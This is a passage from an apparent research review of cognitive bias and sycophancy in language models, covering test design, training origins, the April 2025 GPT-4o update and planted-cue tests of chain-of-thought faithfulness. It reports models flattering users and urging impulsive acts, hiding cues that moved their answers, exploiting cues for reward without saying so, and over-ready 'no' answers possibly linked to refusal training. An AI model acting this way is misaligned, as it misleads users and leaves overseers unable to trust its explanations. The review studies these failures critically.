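Bigger models clearly gave fewer biased answers, up to about 32 billion parameters. But bigger models also know more and make fewer mistakes of every kind, so without controls for general ability, we can't tell how much of the decline comes from reduced bias. This may explain why Knipper and colleagues found a benefit from size and Malberg and colleagues did not.

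The paper's main figure for the effect of model size is also hard to interpret. According to its abstract, models above 32 billion parameters reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", but according to its conclusion, they reduce susceptibility by up to 39.5 percent. The difference between the best and worst of the 45 models, 57.3 minus 17.8, is also exactly 39.5 percentage points. If the figure comes from that difference, it compares two models from different companies with different training, and isn't an estimate of the effect of size.

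More detailed prompts usually reduced bias. Between the least detailed prompts and the best of the more detailed ones, biased answers fell from 27.8 to 12.9 percent for availability, from 52.7 to 43.9 percent for framing, and only from 38.9 to 35.1 percent for anchoring. But the share of answers showing overattribution, which means blaming people's character for behaviour that their circumstances may explain, rose from 33.3 to 47.7 percent when the prompt listed subtasks for the model to work through. The paper's abstract gives a smaller increase of 8.8 percent. Knipper and colleagues suspect that the added details drew attention to the misleading part of the scenario.

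They also advise users to ask "How much Y should I get?" rather than whether they need more than some amount. The advice fits the budget experiment, where the treatment is a question of the second kind.

### Which results still hold?

A bias that researchers measured in 2024 may have disappeared since. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) tested this by repeating the original set-ups of 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. The findings ranged from sycophancy and cultural bias to miscounted letters and invented references.

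For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the effect's size against the models' release dates and read off the line's value for September 2026. A relative effect of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it is gone. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
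| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Most of the findings that no longer hold were failures of ability. In 2023, for example, 55 percent of the references that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake, whereas GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. Findings about preferences and judgments held up more often. The three effects that grew were models' tendency to favour their own text when judging quality, their tendency to match praise to the user's preferences, and their poor random-number generation.

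Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired. Newer models no longer tend to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, but their praise depends more than before on what the user likes. This may be because developers can easily train a model to defend a known answer, whereas there is no answer key for the quality of a poem or a business plan. A test that only checks whether a model keeps its correct answers would miss sycophantic praise.

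*Nature* reported the analysis in November 2026. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which describes that report, the vanished traits lasted an average of about 16 months after publication. Models stopped overcomplicating simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the behavior, but kept describing Black women disproportionately often as resilient for more than three years. The average understates how long a typical trait will last because it excludes the 28 findings that haven't expired.

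There are other reasons for caution about the analysis. A finding can expire in the fitted trend while the effect remains strong in some models. Widely cited papers may be widely cited partly because they found unusually large effects, so repeating them would tend to find smaller effects even if models had not changed. An average over such different findings is also a poor guide to anchoring or framing in particular. Finally, the analysis is a blog post without peer review, although Turner (2026) makes the fair point in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that months of review might have made the results stale before they appeared. He gives the example of a journal article from April 2026 that drew conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o alone. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes the same problem in research on AI therapy.

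The bias studies have this problem too. The newest models in the retest came out in September 2026, which gives a convenient date to compare them with:

| Study | Some of the newest models it tested | Distance from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malberg and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 | About two years |
| Knipper and colleagues | GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About a year and a half |
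| *The Long Road to the Same Answer* | GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Almost a year |
| Queen and Zou | GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None |

Neither 0.39 nor 17.8 percent is therefore a reliable estimate of the size of a bias in today's strongest models. Of the two classic effects, anchoring looks more likely to have survived, because it was the only one of six biases in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* that still went in the same direction as in humans. The least biased model that Knipper and colleagues tested, o4-mini, gave the framing answer in 5.9 percent of cases and the anchored answer in 27.9 percent.

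An old bias measurement may no longer apply to a model, even if the model's name hasn't changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from five providers decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test three times over 13 months. These are social rather than cognitive biases, but the difficulty is the same. One model, called under the same identifier a year later, showed a significantly different pattern of bias. When providers retired a model, its successor had the same bias, but the size and form of the bias differed. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of such changes, so a company that relies on a bias test may have no time to repeat it before the model changes.

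## When is a shifted answer a mistake?

A shifted answer is a mistake only if the added feature should not have shifted it, and this is often open to dispute. Thorstad's *Cognitive bias in large language models*, a philosophy paper on PhilArchive, gives the example of house prices. Listing prices carry information about what houses are worth, so a buyer who disregarded them would be ignoring evidence. Yet psychologists often cite people's willingness to pay more for a house with a higher listing price as anchoring. A number or an opinion in a prompt can be evidence, just as a listing price can.

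Thorstad takes arguments that philosophers and psychologists developed to defend people against charges of irrationality and applies them to language models. He counts a model's answer as biased only if the same answer would be a bias in a person, then re-examines three published allegations of bias.

### Three alleged biases

In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards: an ace, a king, a two and a seven. They choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an ace on one side, it has a two on the other". Only an ace without a two can break the rule, so the logical choice is the ace and the seven. People tend to turn over the ace and the two, and far fewer than ten percent make the logical choice.

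The psychologists Oaksford and Chater defended this choice in 1994. They argued that people want to know whether aces and twos go together at all, and assume that both are fairly rare. Suppose one front in ten is an ace and one back in five is a two. The ace and king show their fronts, while the two and seven show their backs. Someone thinks it equally likely that every ace has a two on its back or that the two sides are unrelated. The last column below shows how much turning each card is expected to reduce their uncertainty, where 1 bit would settle the question.

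| Card | Possible other side | Chance if every ace has a two | Chance if unrelated | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | Two | 100% | 20% | 0.61 bits |
| Two | Ace | 50% | 10% | 0.15 bits |
| Seven | Ace | 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| King | Two | 11% | 20% | 0.01 bits |

With these numbers, turning over the two is nearly three times as informative as turning over the seven, because a seven rarely has an ace behind it even if the rule is false.

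Dasgupta and colleagues gave versions of the card task to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. It made the logical choice at most about half the time, and at most a fifth of the time in many conditions. It had a marked tendency to turn over the two cards named in the rule. Thorstad concludes that these results are no better evidence of bias in Chinchilla than similar results are in people. He adds that Chinchilla's choices became much more logical after five rounds of practice, which suggests that it could reason logically but had interpreted the task differently.

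This shows that turning over the 2 card can be reasonable, but not that Chinchilla turned it over for a good reason. A model that just picked the two cards named in the rule would make the same choice, and could also learn the expected answer with practice.

Thorstad's argument is stronger for availability bias. Lin and Ng (2023) trained GPT-3 to classify descriptions of drug pairs into five categories. One category, "no interaction", made up 85.2 percent of the data. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and argued that an unbiased model would choose each category 20 percent of the time. GPT-3 chose "no interaction" far more often, and they called the excess availability bias.

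But a model that has learned that most pairs don't interact should use that knowledge when it has little other information. As Thorstad points out, the 20 percent standard is also arbitrary, because merging the other four categories into one would raise it to 50 percent without changing anything about the drugs. He expects the preference for "no interaction" to grow with more training data, but the excess rose from 26 percentage points after 10 examples to 78 after 100, then fell to 52 after all 25,296.

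Thorstad's third case is the anchoring experiment by Jones and Steinhardt, in which Codex copied lines from a faulty function placed before a programming problem. Thorstad objects that the faulty function was relevant, since it resembled the correct solution and often began with lines copied from that solution. He adds that Codex had learned from prompts that people mostly wrote in good faith, so its training gave it little basis for treating the function as misleading. To show a bias, Jones and Steinhardt would have to show that Codex gave the function too much weight, and he says they didn't try.

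I think the model gave too much weight to the faulty functions in its prompts. Each function was evidence of what to write, but the prompt also described what the program should do and gave examples of correct inputs and outputs, which were better evidence against copying the function. For example, one kind of faulty function printed a value instead of returning it, which a programmer could have noticed by checking it against those examples.

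Thorstad also argues more generally that if people and language models are built very differently and still give the same odd answers, those answers may be reasonable responses to the problem. This argument is weaker because the models learned from text that people wrote, and may have learned people's mistakes from it.

He doesn't claim to have shown that models are free of all biases, and none of his three cases involves a number that the prompt describes as random.

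### A user's opinion as evidence

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70 percent and answer B 30 percent. A user who is right 60 percent of the time on such questions says the answer is B. If A is true, the user had a 40 percent chance of saying B, and if B is true, a 60 percent chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, multiplies the model's original odds by the ratio of these chances:

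$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{user says } B)}{P(B \mid \text{user says } B)} = \frac{7}{3} \times \frac{4}{6} = \frac{28}{18}$$

The probability of A is now 28/46, or 61 percent. The model should become less confident but still answer A. It should switch to B only if the user were right more than 70 percent of the time.

The justified drop can be much larger in a multiple-choice test. Suppose there are ten options, the model's remaining 30 percent is spread evenly over the other nine, and a mistaken user is equally likely to pick any of the nine wrong options. The same opinion then lowers A from 70 to 49 percent and raises B from 3 to 32 percent, because a mistaken user was unlikely to pick B in particular. A is still the best answer. Both calculations assume that the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model and the user relied on the same misleading website, the user's opinion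 adds little.

Final answers would hide such shifts, so in *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked six models for probabilities. The questions included how a negotiation would end and whether an action was moral. For each question, the models gave the probability of an outcome, the probability of a piece of evidence with and without that outcome, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. Bayes' rule determines what the last probability should be from the others.

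They then repeated the last question with an opinion added. In one version a named third party believed the outcome would occur, and in another the user did. The third-party version is a useful control because that person's opinion should be worth roughly as much as the user's. If the answer shifts more when the opinion is the user's, the extra shift looks like sycophancy.

All six models shifted their answers further when the opinion was the user's than when it was a third party's. The extra shift would move an estimate of 50 percent to about 52 percent in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, and to about 76 percent in the very small Llama 3.2 1B. In GPT-4o mini, the third party's opinion alone produced about four fifths of the total shift, so a tester who left out that control would have overstated the model's sycophancy about fivefold.

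The comparison with Bayes' rule is less informative, because the target value leaves out the user's opinion. A model that gave the opinion exactly the weight it deserved would miss the target. The models' probabilities were also inconsistent before anyone offered an opinion, typically 20 to 45 percentage points away from the Bayesian value. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy increased the error when a model's estimate was already too high and usually reduced it when the estimate was too low. This follows almost automatically, since the opinion pushed estimates upwards in both cases.

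Newer models respond to the quality of the evidence, though not always by the right amount. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 questions they could answer correctly, and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer much more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They also did so more often when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

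The user still influenced the models more than a neutral third party did, which fits the result from *BASIL*. But the user's claim had about the same effect when the prompt stated that only a private grader would see the answer. This counts against the idea that the models agreed in order to please the user, and suggests that they treated the claim as evidence and gave it too much weight.

A model that rarely agrees with users isn't necessarily better at weighing evidence. In a further test, half the questions were ones the model had first answered wrongly, where the added claim supported the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27 and 98 percent. Opus 5 was hard to mislead and also hard to correct. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of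 answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right, because the model doesn't have the answer key.

Some shifts are hard to defend on any reading of the evidence. According to *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" often made Claude replace its recommended price with the one the user had suggested, even when that suggestion was implausible. ChatGPT revised its price more cautiously. The question contains almost no information about the right price, so it gives the model little reason to change its recommendation.

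### The same number from two sources

Testers can check whether a model uses a number as evidence by keeping the number the same and changing its stated source. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) did this with 50 factual questions. The number, or anchor, was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributed it to an unrelated random-number generator, and another attributed it to a reliable reference source.

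The estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved little towards the random numbers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an average anchoring index of about 0.95 (calculated on logarithms), so its estimates were almost as far apart as the anchors. Qwen3-8B's shift is a clear mistake, because a number described as random is not evidence.

The stronger models' good results are harder to interpret. GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many pilot questions correctly that Jhang withdrew its formal anchoring tests, as he did for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that can already answer a question correctly should ignore both numbers, even the one from the "reliable" source, which is off by a factor of 1.5. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle questions that are hard for it.

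According to Jhang, *AnchorBench* (2026), by Borjigin, Hermann, Cyron and Aydin, similarly separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across the different ways they can enter the prompt. Relevance seems to affect anchoring. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), Huang, Bie and colleagues found weaker anchoring on numerical questions than on their other questions, and attribute this to the anchors being irrelevant. Some of what researchers report as anchoring may therefore be models using numbers that looked relevant.

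The same distinction may help explain why studies disagree about status-quo bias. If a prompt describes an option as the current policy, a model can reasonably infer that somebody chose it for a reason. Jhang removed the basis for that inference by stating that the status quo or the default was picked at random and that switching cost nothing. None of the formal tests then confirmed an effect, though advice from someone who had reviewed the circumstances still changed the answers a lot. These results don't rule out status-quo bias, but they suggest that some earlier studies may have measured how models respond to implied advice.

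### Problems with the tests

Even if everyone agrees on what the right answer is, the test may not measure the bias.

One problem is that models may have read the questions before. In the Linda problem, a famous example from 1983, people read about a politically active woman and judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Binz and Schulz found the same error in GPT-3, which may have learned it from discussions of the problem. Jhang reports that Chadimová and colleagues (2024) reduced the error in a modified version by replacing the suggestive words with meaningless codes. This suggests that particular words trigger the error, but either a stereotype or a memory of the problem could explain why.

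New questions deal with memorisation only if there are enough of them. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* tested five models on a pricing scenario, with 20 runs for each of two conditions. It reports a significant effect for GPT-4o and a smaller one for GPT-4.5. The other three models gave identical answers on every run, so their 20 runs provided no more information than one. Repeating a prompt shows how a model responds to that prompt, but not how the bias varies between prompts. If the anchoring index varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3, its average has a standard error of 0.13 over five questions and 0.04 over 50.

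Testers can also blame the number for a shift that the prompt's wording caused. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of the eight models gave significantly lower grades when they saw information about an earlier score. Part of that shift also appeared when the prompt presented the task as a revision without the full information about the earlier score. The difference between these two conditions doesn't isolate the number's effect either, because the prompts differed in other ways.

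Researchers have to make many such choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists some for a single anchoring test: nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways to present the anchor, five questions, and two rules for handling outliers. These combine into 2,430 versions of the experiment. A researcher who tries several versions and publishes the most striking result can report a bias that most of the others wouldn't show.

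Finally, experiments designed for people may not suit models. Schedl and colleagues warn that studies of models often borrow set-ups from psychology that have implications for human performance. For example, Tversky and Kahneman's participants could watch the wheel of fortune spin, but a model has only a sentence about a wheel. People seldom mention a number for no reason in ordinary text, so a model may have grounds to treat the number as relevant. Psychologists also disagree about how to define and test some of these effects.

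The human result may not be reliable either. In a comment on the LessWrong post *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a reader cites a 2008 study that found people anchored on numbers that happened to be in their surroundings. A replication with a much larger sample found no effect. Plenty of other evidence supports anchoring in people, but a model that ignores such incidental numbers may not differ from people.

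### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test needs new questions that the model finds difficult, and a measurement of how confident it is before it sees the number or opinion. It also needs sources of different quality, so that the correct shift isn't always zero. Take the model that gives A 70 percent. If a source that is right 60 percent of the time says B, the probability of A should fall to 61 percent. If a source that is right 90 percent of the time says B, it should fall to 21 percent:

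| Behaviour | A after the 60% source | A after the 90% source |
|---|---|---|
| Correct updating | 61% | 21% |
| Ignoring both sources | 70% | 70% |
| Treating both sources as 90% reliable | 21% | 21% |

A model that ignores every source would look nearly perfect on a test that used only the weaker source. The sources should also be right on some questions, so that refusing to update lowers a model's score.

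To separate sycophancy from ordinary updating, testers should attribute the same claim to the user and to a third party with the same stated record. For anchoring, they should compare a random number with the same number from an informed source, using a matched control for each. They should use several wordings and count each question, rather than each run, as one piece of evidence. They should also publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, as Jhang did for his main experiments.

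## Where in training do the biases come from?

Pretraining and post-training both contribute to a model's biases. When researchers swapped training data between models, a model's overall pattern of biases depended more on its base model than on the examples used to turn it into an assistant. But post-training can also add biases that the base model doesn't show, and a single update can make a model much more sycophantic.

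The two relevant parts of post-training are instruction tuning, which uses examples of good answers, and preference training, which usually comes afterwards and uses human feedback.

### Base models and their tuned versions

The obvious experiment is to give a base model and its post-trained version the same bias test. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues did this in *Instructed to Bias* (2023), with models that are now of historical interest. One test was for the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue a sure outcome. The control offers a choice between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The treatment multiplies both chances by four, which makes the $4,000 80 percent likely and the $3,000 certain. People tend to switch to the $3,000, even though the ratio between the chances is the same.

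Another test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. The control used arguments about made-up things, and the treatment used the same kind of arguments about real things. The scores below, which have a maximum of 1, show how much more often a model chose the sure option, or accepted a valid argument with a believable conclusion, in the treatment than in the control.

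| Model | Training | Certainty effect | Belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | Base | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instruction tuning and human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| T5 | Base | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 |

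Every tuned model scored higher for bias than its base model, though two of the differences (T5 on certainty and DaVinci-002 on belief) weren't statistically significant. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies biases.

However, a base model can also score near zero because it ignores the content of the question, and so can't show a bias that depends on that content. In a test with products to choose from, the original GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. When the researchers gave the Mistral base model a few unrelated examples of the question format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. So Mistral may have had that bias before tuning. The other base models still scored low with examples, so it's unclear whether this is true of base models in general.

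### Swapping the training data

Comparing a base model with its tuned version doesn't show whether the tuning data supplied a bias or only brought it out. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, designed an experiment to find out, which they call cross-tuning:

1. They took two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction data that developers had used for each. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations. T5's data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks.
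2. They trained both base models on both datasets, which gives four combinations.
3. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples. This made twelve models.
4. They measured 32 biases in every model, 30 of them with the tests by Malberg and colleagues, so that a list of 32 scores described each model.
5. They checked which models had similar lists.

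Researchers can test whether biases come from the instruction data or the base model by checking which models have more similar biases, those that share a dataset or those that share a base.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.014 |

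The silhouette score measures how much closer the models are to their own group than to the other. It is near 0 when the grouping is meaningless and 1 when the groups are perfectly separate. Grouping by base model separated the models clearly better than grouping by instruction data, and the same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

The direction of individual biases is further evidence that they come from the base model. With its original instruction data, OLMo moved against the human direction on certainty (−0.13) and on belief bias for valid arguments (−0.32), while T5 moved with it (0.17 and 0.50). After the instruction data was swapped, most models kept the direction of their base model. OLMo had scored only 0.00 and 0.04 on these tests before any tuning, so tuning apparently brought out tendencies that the base models already had and that differed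 between them.

The paper's conclusion that pretraining mainly shapes the biases is slightly stronger than these numbers support. A silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models with different bases were only 12 percent further apart than models with the same base. Chance also affects the biases a good deal. When the researchers retrained the OLMo and T5 base models on their own instruction data and averaged three runs, the bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the developers' versions, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The researchers used a training method that needed less compute than the developers' method, which may explain part of the gap. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and training text, so the experiment can't show that the biases come from human writing.

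Cross-tuning also couldn't trace a bias to assistant training if every kind of assistant training added it, because all twelve models would have it. None of the twelve went through preference training, so the comparison doesn't test its effects.

### A bias that people don't have

Moral advice may be an example of this. In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on the same 22 dilemmas. The models usually preferred doing nothing to acting, and this omission bias was stronger in the models than in the people.

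A second study with 490 participants found the omission bias again, along with a yes–no bias. A model that leans towards "no" will keep quiet if asked whether to report a colleague, but report the colleague if asked whether to keep quiet. All the models except GPT-4o leaned towards "no". 404 Media reports that the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the four models.

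The omission bias isn't necessarily a mistake, since many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The yes–no bias is much harder to defend, because no sensible moral view makes the right act depend on which option the question mentions.

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Only the version tuned as a chatbot had the biases, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. This is one model family, and the base model may have scored low on bias because it answered erratically, as GPT-3 did. But people barely show the yes–no bias, so a model is unlikely to have picked it up by imitating them, which makes post-training a more plausible source. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that training chatbots to decline bad requests makes them say "no" too readily elsewhere.

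### Anchoring and confidence

Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that post-training also affects anchoring, and that anchoring is linked to a model's confidence. In a later paper, Owusu and colleagues take this link to mean that anchoring is a failure of robustness rather than simply a lack of knowledge.

The softmax formula shows why confidence would matter. If an anchor raises the score of the wrong option by 1 on a two-option question, a model that gave the right option a 50 percent probability now gives it 27 percent, while a model that gave it 99 percent now gives it 97 percent. Since the same change in score has a large effect on an undecided model and little effect on a confident one, post-training could change anchoring just by changing the model's confidence. Post-training also changes which internal pathways carry the anchor's influence.

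### How preference training can produce sycophancy

The usual explanation for sycophancy, that raters favour agreement and training rewards it, has three steps.

**Raters favour agreement.** Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five of the AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. All five had been trained with human feedback, so they examined a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the better of two answers. They used a language model to describe each pair by 23 features, including whether an answer was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs. They report that a statistical model using these features predicted people's choices correctly for 71.3 percent of new pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be chosen, even after allowing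 for truthfulness and the other features.

More recent work makes this finding look less damning. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preferring agreement when the user is right doesn't teach the model to flatter. The pressure towards false agreement seems to exist only in some kinds of conversation.

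**The reward model learns the preference.** A reward model gives each answer a score $r$. Developers usually fit the scores so that the probability of an agreeing answer beating a correcting one is

$$P(\text{agree beats correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}})}}$$

If raters choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time, its score has to be higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

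*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than correction. If nine agreeing answers each beat a correction 60 percent of the time and a tenth beats it only 1 percent of the time, agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall. But the average reward of the ten agreeing answers is about 0.1 below the correction's, because the formula that converts win rates into rewards gives a very lopsided loss much more weight than a narrow win.

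**Training amplifies it.** Preference training pushes a model towards high-reward answers while keeping it close to the original model. The same paper analyses an idealized version, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number $\beta$ describes how hard the training pushes. If the original model agrees with a user's false claim with probability $p$, the change in that probability is

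$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{agree}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{correct}\right]\right)$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over all the original model's answers, and the two expectations are averages over its agreeing and correcting answers. Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{agree}\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{correct}\right]$$

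Training makes a model agree with users more often when agreeing answers have a larger average weight than other answers, where an answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward. If training pushes only weakly toward high reward, this simplifies to agreeing answers having a higher average reward. If it pushes strongly, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can be enough, even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

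Even a weak preference for agreement among raters can make a model agree much more often. Suppose the original model agrees with a false claim 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing answer has the 0.41 advantage from the 60 percent example. After training with $\beta = 1$, the model will agree 27 percent of the time. With $\beta = 5$, it will agree 66 percent of the time, more often than the raters did. The factor $p(1-p)$ has the same effect as confidence in the anchoring example. If the original model almost never agrees with a claim, training with a small $\beta$ changes little.

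The researchers tested how often the condition holds by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for about 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers per prompt increased, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest.

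So preference training should reduce sycophancy on many prompts and increase it on others, and the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts. This helps reconcile the theory with Yang and colleagues' finding that most sycophancy was already present before preference training. The formula describes how preference training changes an existing tendency, whose starting value $p$ comes from the earlier stages.

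The paper also conjectures that raters may favour agreement either because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. In the second case, the problem should be worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, since they certainly share the misconception.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that was trained with these ratings as an additional reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

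The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. Its account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time, so the contribution of the thumbs data is unknown.

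OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem for several reasons:

- The standard automated tests looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from users.

The user trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it measured what users like, as the reward did. If users like being agreed with, both measures favour a sycophantic model. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

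### Sycophancy from a warmer tone

A model can become more sycophantic without anyone rewarding agreement. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the preprint of a study published in *Nature* in 2026, tested the effect of training models to use a warmer tone. The training answers were rewritten under instructions to use empathy, reassurance and the language of a trusted friend, while keeping all factual details the same. Models trained on these answers made more errors and became more sycophantic.

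False statements in the training examples are an unlikely cause, because the rewriting was supposed to preserve the facts. Perhaps people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns the tone from human text learns to avoid contradiction too. The instructions also asked for answers that validate the user's feelings, and a model could easily extend that to validating the user's beliefs.

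In the GPT-4o episode, sycophancy didn't come up explicitly in OpenAI's hands-on testing, partly because some of the expert testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. If warmth and sycophancy are as closely connected as the experiment suggests, those testers may have noticed the sycophancy but described it as a change in tone and style.

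## Does a model's explanation say what moved its answer?

A model's explanation often omits what moved its answer. When a planted cue changes the answer, the chain of thought leaves out the cue in between a tenth and nearly all cases, depending on the model, the cue and the method of counting. Some researchers take this omission as evidence that chains of thought misrepresent how models reach their answers, while others think it is often no worse than leaving a detail out of a summary.

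### The planted-cue test

The test uses a bias with a known cause to check an explanation. It usually goes like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the questions where the model switches to the answer that the cue points to.
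4. Count how many of the chains of thought for those questions mention the cue.

Suppose the model answers 100 questions and the cue makes it change its answer on 40 of them. If 10 of those 40 chains of thought mention the cue, the acknowledgment rate is 10/40, or 25 percent. The other 60 questions don't count, because nothing shows that the cue affected them.

An overseer can't tell from the rate alone how often hidden influence occurs. Here, 30 of the 100 answers changed without any mention of the cue. If a model with the same 25 percent rate changed only 4 answers in 100, just 3 would change without mentioning the cue.

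Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, for example by arranging worked examples so that the answers followed a positional pattern. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their explanations. Instead, the models interpreted the evidence selectively to support the answer the feature favoured.

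That study came before reasoning models, whose long chains of thought give them far more room to mention a cue. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models with six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25 percent of the cases where the cue changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also found that when models learned to exploit cues for reward through reinforcement learning, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

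### Twelve open models and six cues

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. He used 498 questions on academic subjects and adapted the six cues from Chen and colleagues. The table leaves out the sixth cue, which moved the suggested answer to position A, because it changed too few answers to be informative. The last two columns show the share of changed answers where the chain of thought acknowledged the cue, according to two scoring methods.

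| Cue in the prompt | Changed answers | Language-model judge | Keywords first, then a panel of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
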